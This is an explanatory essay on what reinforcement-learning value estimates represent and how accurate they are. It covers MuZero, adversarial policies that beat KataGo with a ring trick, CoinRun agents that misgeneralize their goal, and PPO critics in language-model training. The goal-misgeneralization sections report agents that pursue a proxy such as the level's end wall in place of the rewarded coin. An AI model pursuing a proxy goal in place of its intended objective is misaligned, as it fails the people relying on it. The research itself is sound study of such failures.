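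MuZero computes its value estimate from a hidden state that need not stand for a board, so it is unclear what the estimate is about. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that the predictive models in reinforcement learning stand for states of the algorithm's own formally defined environment, not things in the physical world, and that the measure of success is reward, not truth. This describes MuZero's hidden states reasonably well, but it fits the value estimate less well because training compares each estimate with the result of an actual game.

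A hidden state may not itself describe a board position, but the moves that led to it identify one. After three imagined moves, the value estimate is for the position those moves would produce from the present board. We can check the estimate by playing the moves on a real board and finishing the game many times. If it is wrong, we still won't know whether the error lies in the hidden state or in the value computed from it. This check isn't possible for illegal sequences of moves, which have no true value for the estimate to match. MuZero can in principle evaluate such sequences because it rules out illegal moves only at the first step of its search, though Schrittwieser and colleagues say the network quickly learns to give those moves little probability.

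### Over 99% confident and about to lose

KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu that learns much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human professional on even terms. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games. It could run KataGo's network on any position while searching, but could not see the network's connection strengths.

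The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The adversary wins only by this trick, and human amateurs beat it easily.

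| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but slowly, probably because the search gets its evaluations from the same value network. A simulation that stops before the capture adds another mistaken estimate to the average.

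Wang and colleagues also recorded KataGo's predicted chance of winning during these games. It stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's predictions for the same games were less confident and changed more slowly.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. It also worked when the bot had a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

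### Defences, and the position in 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches.

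| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| More such positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All four attacks in the table use a ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations. The defences still made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) mixes the two network designs and reports a large drop in the success rate of ring attacks, from about 70%.

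KataGo has kept improving since then. Its training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that a newer, transformer-based design makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. But the ring attack also beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer, so the new design alone is no reason to think the fault has gone. Value estimates also go wrong without a hostile opponent. In February 2026, an update to the KataGo opening books for the 9-by-9 board changed the verdict on various lines from drawn to won or lost, or the reverse.

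### Misrepresentation or bad play?

A Go program can play badly without misrepresenting anything, for example if its policy network gives the saving move so little probability that the search never examines it. KataGo computes a separate estimate of the likely result, and this estimate was badly wrong in the games KataGo lost to the adversary. We could identify that error even if KataGo made no further moves.

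The error also helps explain the bad moves. As long as the value network rates the ring as safe, the search finds no gain in rescuing it, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. Shea expects this pattern from misrepresentation.

KataGo consistently makes this mistake when there is a large loop of stones, but solves similar problems when there isn't one. In *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion of the attack, Wu suggests that KataGo learned a way of counting a group's adjacent empty points that works when the stones branch like a tree and fails when they form a loop. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the loop in one of them. The network's activity differed sharply in a few places in one layer, and training on positions with loops had changed the activity in much the same places.

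A serious objection is that KataGo's value network learned from games in which KataGo played both sides, so a loss to another opponent need not show that its estimate was false. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, broadcasters' models gave Shin a 99% chance at the start. Shin lost the first game, and Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that the predicted advantage shifted to KataGo at Shin's 103rd move. Shin won the next two games and the match, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. A 99% estimate could be correct for two equally strong programs playing from the opening position and still be far too high for a human facing KataGo.

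The ring games might be similar. Perhaps a copy of KataGo playing in the adversary's place would also miss the capture, and 99% would be about right for KataGo against itself. The adversary's more cautious estimates don't refute this, because its network was trained to predict a different set of games. To find out, we would have to restart from the ring positions many times with KataGo on both sides, since the win rates against the adversary don't measure how KataGo does against itself.

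Some evidence already counts against the objection. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluates the decisive positions more accurately when it searches further, so the original estimate conflicts with the one the same network produces with more search. As an estimate of the result under best play, the 99% is false once the ring can no longer be saved. Many players use KataGo to analyse their own games, and they usually want to know who is winning on the board, not what would happen if two copies of KataGo both made the same mistake.

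## What the critic responds to in the game CoinRun

The ring attack on KataGo relied on positions that were rare in its training. In the game CoinRun, researchers produced a similar failure by changing one detail of a familiar task. The player's character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past moving enemies, spinning saws and pits of lava to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, and reaching it ends the run. A run also ends if the character hits a hazard or uses up 1,000 steps, according to *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023). Each level has a new random layout, but in the standard game the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

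Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined an agent that had practised CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and failed about 1 level in 200. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. One neural network takes a single small image of the screen and has nine outputs for the actor and one for the critic. If we count the reward for reaching the coin as 1, the critic estimates the chance of reaching it, with a small discount for delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the correct estimate is about 0.90 when the agent is 100 steps from the coin and certain to reach it.

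### Dividing the estimate among objects

Attribution methods divide a network's output among the things that contributed to it. Hilton and colleagues applied one called integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they had found units that respond to particular objects. If aᵢ is the activity of unit i, then

attribution of unit i = aᵢ × average slope of the estimate with respect to aᵢ

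The average covers a path along which all the layer's activities rise together from zero to their actual levels. The attributions add up to the critic's estimate minus the estimate it would give if the whole layer were at zero.

A simpler method uses only the slope at the actual activity, which can miss a unit's contribution. Suppose the estimate is 2a − a², where a is the activity of a single unit, and that activity is 1. The unit has raised the estimate from 0 to 1, but the slope at 1 is 2 − 2 = 0, so the simpler method gives the unit no credit. Integrated gradients gives it full credit, because the slope falls steadily from 2 to 0 along the path from 0 to 1 and averages 1.

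Hilton and colleagues then used a statistical method to combine the attributions into a few groups and named each group after the parts of the screen that activated it most. Coins usually raised the critic's estimate, while saws and enemies usually lowered it.

Some attributions had an unexpected sign. In one scene, the saw group raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when things in the game tend to appear together, as the coin and a long wall do at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. They point out that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also add 2 for the wall and ignore the coin:

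| Points for coin | Points for wall | Both in view | Only the wall | Only the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

If the coin and the wall always appear together in training, these rules fit the reward equally well. Attribution can help show which rule a network uses on a given image, but it is less reliable on new levels, where the units that detect coins may respond differently. Starting the attribution path at zero activity is convenient, but another starting point would divide the credit differently.

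The critic can also rely on cues that have nothing to do with coins, walls or hazards. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, and attribution traced much of that estimate to irrelevant background objects. They suspect the network had memorized how many steps remained. This agent completed nearly every training level but only about 63% of new ones, compared with over 99% for agents trained on 100,000 levels.

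### False coins and missed saws

To find the critic's mistakes, Hilton and colleagues looked for steps where events turned out much better or worse than it had estimated. In one case, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin group. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching character activated the saw group. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

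The agent's failures often had a different cause. The network has no memory, so it can't account for anything that is no longer visible. In one run, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the character was in mid-air, and by the time the saw came back into view it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform the character was about to land on dropped out of view. The critic has to give the same estimate to all situations that look the same, just as the critic in the pole-balancing controller does for all states in the same box.

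To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that the activity pattern for one kind of hazard no longer reached the next layer. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit when it failed:

| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
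| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended hazard. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the 0.97%. Removing the saw pattern did much less harm than making the saws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, so the extra collisions show that the actor relied on features that Hilton and colleagues had found by studying the critic's output. A trained PPO actor doesn't use the value estimate to select actions, so the collisions are not evidence that the estimate guided the agent's moves.

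### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 standard levels and then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the reward it was trained on. Getting stuck or running into saws would instead be a failure of capability. Under their formal definition, the agent must receive low reward, and its path must be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary rule of movement. Because the goal is inferred from behaviour alone, the definition applies equally to agents without a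 critic.

The researchers also trained agents on mixtures of standard levels and levels with randomly placed coins. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced these misses further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents trained only on standard levels missed the coin less often than that, so these agents may not have ignored it completely.

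Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training method and a network with memory. Their standard agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it found coins by accident. Placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make an agent seek it wherever it appeared.

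Such a small change doesn't always work. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents kept heading for that corner until the cheese's position had varied over a fairly large area in training. How easily the network can detect each cue also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a task that rewards agents for reaching cheese, with a dish as the misleading cue. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels were much more likely to pursue the dish when several parts of the input encoded its position instead of one. Training methods that select levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return were less affected, because they found the rare levels that place the cheese and the dish apart and used them more often.

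### A critic that peaks at the wall

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is consistent with a critic that responds only to the end wall. Their attribution maps, made with the simpler slope method, also highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin, but they caution that the maps don't rule out some influence from the coin.

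Hilton's published agent also ran past the coin when Langosco's team tested it on levels where the coin had been moved. Attribution had credited the coin in standard levels, but that didn't show the agent would seek it elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. An actor that followed the critic's estimate would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, the actor kept moving right, which was apparently its goal, and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

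They describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that the actor learned an unreliable substitute for the critic's unreliable substitute for the coin. This is plausible for moves made early in a level. PPO adds up the TD errors that follow an action, and with their settings the weight of each error falls by about 5% per step. The error at the coin therefore has 35% of its full weight when PPO updates an action taken 20 steps earlier, and 7% for an action 50 steps earlier. Most of the training signal for early moves comes from changes in the critic's estimates. For the last few moves, though, the real reward has a large direct effect, so the actor didn't learn only from the critic.

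The actor and critic also need different information. In standard levels, moving right is usually a good choice however far away the coin is, but the correct value depends on that distance, so a landmark such as the wall is more useful to the critic. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point with an imaginary factory inspector. The inspector only needs to know whether the current part is faulty to choose well, but also needs to know how many parts are left to predict the total reward. Garcin's team trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, with either one shared network or separate networks for the actor and critic. When the networks were separate, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which level the agent was in, and the actor's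 carried 20% less. Langosco's actor and critic shared most of one network but still responded to different things.

The critic is sometimes right when the actor is wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero, on puzzles with one clearly winning move. In some puzzles, the middle layers of its network favoured the winning move but the final policy output favoured another. In 97.0% of these, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one the policy favoured. In a real game, Leela's search uses both outputs, so the value estimate could correct the choice, but a CoinRun agent has no search.

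### Wrong about reward, or right about the wall?

Suppose the character has just jumped over a coin. The end wall is 100 steps ahead, the character could turn back and reach the coin in 20, and there are no hazards. The correct number depends on what the critic is estimating:

| Possible content | Standard level, 100 steps from the end | Just after missing the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Return under the actor's present policy | 0.90 | about 0 |
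| Best return that any policy could achieve | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Return if the wall gave the reward | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In standard levels the three quantities are equal. In the new level, if the critic's estimate keeps rising as the agent approaches the wall, regardless of the coin, it matches only the third quantity. But this doesn't prove that the critic represents the wall, because a mistaken estimate of reward could produce the same numbers.

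A useful test would be a Monte Carlo check in the new levels, measuring how often and how soon the actor reaches the wall and the coin. If the critic's estimates closely matched the results for the wall, even near enemies and saws, the critic would be tracking arrival at the wall accurately. If they matched the results for neither the wall nor the coin, the critic would be unreliable in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues report averages that show the estimate rising near the wall, but not how well it matches the chance of getting there.

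A second test would remove the coin and leave learning switched on. Suppose the character reaches the wall, where the critic's estimate is 1, and the run ends without a reward. The TD error is 0 − 1 = −1, so the critic lowers its estimate for the wall even though the character reached it. This makes the estimate a better prediction of reward but a worse measure of whether the character has reached the wall. That result favours the view that the critic was wrong about reward, as do theories on which content is determined by function or by error correction.

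The critic learned from the reward, which is a number, and the coin and the wall are both just cues to it. Nothing in standard training separates the two cues, so the critic's history gives no reason to prefer one over the other, but its estimate is still about the reward. Similarly, someone who expects a shop to be open because its lights are on has a belief about the shop, and that belief is false if the staff went home and forgot to turn the lights off.

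In Langosco's tests, however, learning was off and the actor didn't consult the critic. So if the critic's high estimates at the wall were false estimates of reward, that was because of how the agent had acquired and used them in training.

### Changing one thing at a time

Newer studies test value estimates by changing only one detail of a scene. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. One of the last is mining a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.61% of these situations, the critic's estimate was highest when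 both were present.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned when a diamond can be mined. Their test is too weak to show this, because a critic that always added 0.3 to its estimate for a diamond and 0.2 for a pickaxe would also pass. A stricter test would check whether the diamond raises the estimate more when the agent has the pickaxe. They made this kind of comparison for water and found that in 82% of situations, having water nearby raised the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

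They also found that the critic used the agent's inventory to judge how much reward was left. They took 10,000 pairs of early and late moments and swapped the inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, the critic's estimate at both moments was lower with the late inventory than with the early one. In normal play this is a sensible cue, since an agent with many tools has already earned most of the rewards. But if an experimenter gave an early agent those tools and the game continued, the agent could still earn the rewards, so the lower estimate would probably be wrong. The inventory misleads the critic here in the same way as the wall does in CoinRun.

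Researchers have also looked for value estimates inside language models that have no separate critic output. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of the units as with all of them. Setting the most important 1% of units in a single early layer to zero cut one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested, but hardly changed accuracy on factual questions. Zeroing random units instead left accuracy on the mathematics problems at 74.6%.

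Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The units clearly matter for reasoning, but units that carried out arithmetic could produce the same pattern without representing the chance of success. A stronger test would be to raise or lower the units' activity slightly and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to abandon a line of reasoning. That likelihood should change if the model uses these units to estimate whether the line will succeed.

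## How accurate the critics of language models are

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often add a critic during training and discard it afterwards. Its estimates are easier to check than those of a robot's critic, because anyone with the model can return to any point in an answer and let the model continue from there.

### The chance of finishing correctly

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. Each action only adds a token to the text, so all the uncertainty comes from the model's choices. In mathematics, a program typically compares the final answer with the known solution and gives the last token a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. All earlier tokens get a reward of 0.

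Developers usually set γ to 1, so the return from every point in an answer equals the final reward. The true value of a state is then the probability that the current model will finish correctly from there. If about 30 in 100 continuations of a half-written answer end correctly, its value is about 0.3.

The critic often starts as a copy of the language model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual change, which replaces the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Training then moves this number towards the final reward at every token of every answer.

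To check a critic's estimate, researchers feed the unfinished text back to the language model, sample many continuations and calculate the fraction that end correctly. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 for each state. The standard error of that fraction is largest when the true value is 0.5, at √(0.5 × 0.5 / 256), or about 0.03.

### What PPO does with the estimate

PPO, the method that trained the CoinRun agents, is also the usual way to train a language model with a critic. John Schulman and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The model writes a batch of answers, and PPO estimates an advantage A for each token. It then adjusts the model to increase the average of

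min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the token's probability was 0.10. PPO's objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if the advantage is negative.

The advantages usually come from generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues had introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It adds up the TD errors from the present step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

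A = δ₁ + (γλ)δ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Suppose a model writes an answer in three steps, and the critic's estimates before the steps are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. With no discounting (γ = 1), the TD errors are 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3.

| λ | Advantage of step 1 | Advantage of step 2 | Advantage of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
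| 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

With λ = 0, each step gets credit only for the change in the critic's estimate, so the first step counts as good. With λ = 1, the estimates of later states cancel out, and each step's credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before that step. The first step now counts as bad because this answer failed. Over many answers, though, the successes and failures average out to the correct advantage.

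Estimates therefore depend heavily on the critic when λ is low and more on chance when it is high. The length of the answer also affects the choice of λ. If the weight falls by 5% per step, as it did for the CoinRun agents, a TD error 100 tokens later has 0.6% of its full weight. Answers can run to thousands of tokens, so the final reward would barely affect the estimates for early tokens. Most of the 2026 experiments described below set λ to 1.

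With that setting the critic is only a baseline, and by Sutton and Barto's narrow definition it isn't a critic. Its errors add noise to the actor's updates but don't change their average. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, however, that these errors need not cancel within a single batch, and that when PPO updates several times on one batch, they can also affect which tokens PPO clips.

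### Four measures of accuracy

Researchers often monitor a critic by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (return − estimate) / variance of return

Explained variance is 0 for a critic that gives every state the same number, and it has no lower limit. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its sign shows whether the critic is a less noisy baseline than the average return. Even a perfect critic usually scores below 1, because the outcome still depends on which tokens the model samples. An error that is the same in every state does not affect the score.

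Squared error measures how far the critic's estimates are from values obtained from sampled continuations, including any constant error. A stricter test measures how often an estimate falls within a fixed distance, such as 0.05, of the sampled value. Ranking tests check whether the critic gives the highest estimate to the best of several possible next steps.

A critic can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose a model works equally often on an easy problem and a hard one, and on each it is equally likely to take a good step or a bad one. On the easy problem, the true value is 0.9 after the good step and 0.7 after the bad one; on the hard problem, the values are 0.3 and 0.1.

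| Critic | Estimates, in the same order | Explained variance | Mean squared error | Within 0.05 | Ranks the good step higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| Responds only to the problem | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0% | No, it ties them |
| Responds only to the step | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0% | Yes |
| Always 0.1 too high | 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0% | Yes |

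The second critic comes close to the best possible explained variance because most of the predictable variation lies between problems, but its estimates are no use for choosing between two steps. The third critic ranks the steps perfectly but explains almost none of the variance. The fourth has the same squared error as the second, but its estimates distinguish good steps from bad ones.

### Evidence from before 2026

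Doubts about the accuracy of PPO's critics began with research on simulated robots. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained agents to walk and then tested their critics on new data. The critics closely matched their training targets, which included their own earlier estimates, but on a two-legged walker they missed the true values by about 50%.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much the critic reduced the noise in the actor's updates. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 steps, it reduced the noise only a little. A much more accurate baseline, fitted to 5 million steps from the current policy, reduced it far more. Yet agents trained with no baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with the critic, so the critic was very useful even though its estimates were wrong by half.

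Kazemnejad and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematical reasoning. Their critics had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggests they were trained well. The researchers tested the critic of their larger model, which had 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), against sampled continuations. At first, few of its estimates were within 0.05 of the sampled value, and the share rose to only 65% during training. For most of training, the critic picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same point at a rate close to chance. The critic in the table that responds only to the problem has the same strengths and weaknesses.

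The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorized the early parts of answers, which resemble the training data, and generalized poorly to the more varied later parts.

The VinePPO paper proposes replacing the critic with the average result of nine continuations from each step. These averages were within 0.05 of the reference value 70–90% of the time, which is surprising for such a small sample. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are more than 0.05 away. The high accuracy must therefore come mainly from states where success or failure is almost certain.

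VinePPO's updates took up to five times as long as PPO's, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the total time. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so PPO's inaccurate critic had been limiting the actor's learning.

### Estimates that stay flat

Li and colleagues looked at how a critic's estimates change within a single answer. For 64 answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, they estimated the value at 19 points along each answer by sampling 128 to 256 continuations per point. The sampled values often jumped or dropped between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimates barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. It also appeared in a simple maze game, where the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

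They give two explanations. The first starts from the fact that every token in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. The critic's average loss over an answer therefore splits into two parts:

average of (estimate − R)² = (average estimate − R)² + variance of the estimates

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1. If the critic estimates 0.2 at one point in the answer and 0.8 at another, its average squared-error loss is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34. If it estimates 0.5 at both points, the loss is 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the first pair of estimates, so training on this answer favours flat estimates.

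But this can't fully explain the flattening. With enough data, the true values still give the lowest loss, because estimates that rise before successes and fall before failures reduce the loss by more than the variance adds to it. There must be another cause, such as a shortage of data. The same half-written answer rarely appears twice, so the critic has to generalize from similar ones.

The second explanation fits this better. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, and Li and colleagues found that training on them changes the critic's weights in nearly the same direction. Over thousands of almost identical updates, the critic's estimates for these states move closer together.

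One remedy is to train the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long answers. This reduced the squared error in how estimates vary within an answer by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points, respectively. The positions matter as well as the number. Training at three random points gave an average accuracy of 36.6% on mathematics tests, slightly below the 37.6% of ordinary PPO, while training at the chosen points gave 45.6%. Training at 16 or 64 points lost most of the benefit.

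PPO trains and subtracts the critic's estimate separately at each token, so an estimate that doesn't fall after a fatal mistake halfway through is wrong about the state that follows. A flat critic could still be an accurate estimate of something coarser, such as how likely the model is to solve the problem at all.

### Getting the direction right

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether the critic correctly identifies if the chance of success rises or falls as an answer proceeds. At five stages of training an 8-billion-parameter model, they compared the critic's estimates at nine points along each answer with values sampled from a total of 5.9 million continuations. The ordinary critic was right about the direction 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, the model correctly derived that sin²x = 0, then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the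 only solution. The sampled chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Part of the poor score comes from noise in the test. With 128 continuations at each point, the standard error of a difference can reach 0.06, so chance often determines the measured direction of a small change. But the critic did little better when Wang and colleagues trained it on a fixed model and counted only changes larger than one standard error, where it was right 51.2% of the time.

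Their method, TPPO, has the critic output a change at each token instead of a fresh estimate. This works most naturally with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the token if the answer will succeed / its probability if the answer will fail)

At a value of 0.5, the odds of success are 1. A token that is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones raises the odds to 3 and the value to 0.75. If the next token is half as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds fall to 1.5 and the value to 0.6. TPPO's critic adds up the logarithms of these ratios, which it learns from final rewards alone. Bayes' rule describes the true values but doesn't guarantee that the critic will learn the correct ratios.

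On the fixed model, with small changes again excluded, TPPO's critic predicted the direction correctly 53.9% of the time, a real improvement but still close to chance. Wang and colleagues report a larger gain, of 15 to 20 percentage points, in how often the sign of the advantage matched that of an advantage calculated from sampled values. This measure is less informative than it looks, because with λ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, any estimate strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage to a correct answer and a negative one to a wrong answer. Part of the gain may come from TPPO's critic being unable to produce estimates outside that range, as an ordinary critic can.

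The trained models improved much more than the critics' sense of direction did. Both teams started from the same two models and averaged accuracy over the same seven kinds of mathematics test:

| Study | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | Changed critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 45.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | 34.6% | 41.6% |
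| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 37.5% | 45.9% |

With the larger model, ordinary PPO in the first study did better than TPPO in the second. This shows that the size of an improvement depends heavily on how well the ordinary critic was already working. It doesn't show that TPPO is worse, because the studies used different training problems and settings.

### Unfinished answers and noisy scores

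A critic can also learn an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity. Developers limit the length of answers, and many exclude from training any answer that hits the limit, because the rewards for these answers are noisy. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when developers exclude these answers from the critic's training as well as the actor's.

Suppose a model finishes half its answers to a question, gets 80% of those right, and earns nothing for the rest. The true value of the question is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished answers learns 0.8, which is the correct value for those answers. Zhou and colleagues prove that an accurate critic of this kind trains the actor to increase its reward on finished answers but does not directly train it to finish more of them. In a coding task, the reward on finished answers rose while the share of unfinished ones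 approached 100%.

Zhou and colleagues' solution is to exclude unfinished answers from the actor's updates but not the critic's. This worked better than excluding them from both or from neither, but training still had a sudden setback, which led them to find a second fault.

Some questions produce much more variable scores than others. For a given state, the average squared size of the critic's update is proportional to

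(error in the estimate)² + variance of the return

Suppose the critic is wrong by 0.1 on each of two questions, and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 on one and 0.05 on the other. Adding the critic's squared error to the variance of the scores gives 0.26 and 0.0125, so the noisier question has about 21 times as much influence by this measure. As the critic improves, its squared error shrinks and noise accounts for more of each update. EasyPPO divides each question's loss by the standard deviation of its scores. It also splits the critic's batch into four parts, so that an extreme result distorts fewer updates.

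Zhou and colleagues compared EasyPPO with ordinary PPO on coding, mathematics and web-search tasks. EasyPPO's best scores were higher by 1.9, 1.5 and 3.7 points out of 100, respectively, and it was the only method they tested that never collapsed. Most of these comparisons used one run per method, but the coding task used three. None of the EasyPPO runs on that task collapsed, but two of three runs did when the only change was to exclude unfinished answers from the actor's updates.

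One of the rival critics in the coding task reached an explained variance of nearly 1, but only after its actor had collapsed. This was probably because a model that nearly always fails is easy to predict. A rising explained variance can therefore mean that the critic has improved or that the actor has become more predictable.

### Training the critic first

A new critic has to learn while the actor is already using its estimates. In the maze game FrozenLake, Pan and colleagues added random noise to a fully trained critic's estimates and found that the actor did worse as the noise increased. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before the actor began to learn made training faster and steadier, both in FrozenLake and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

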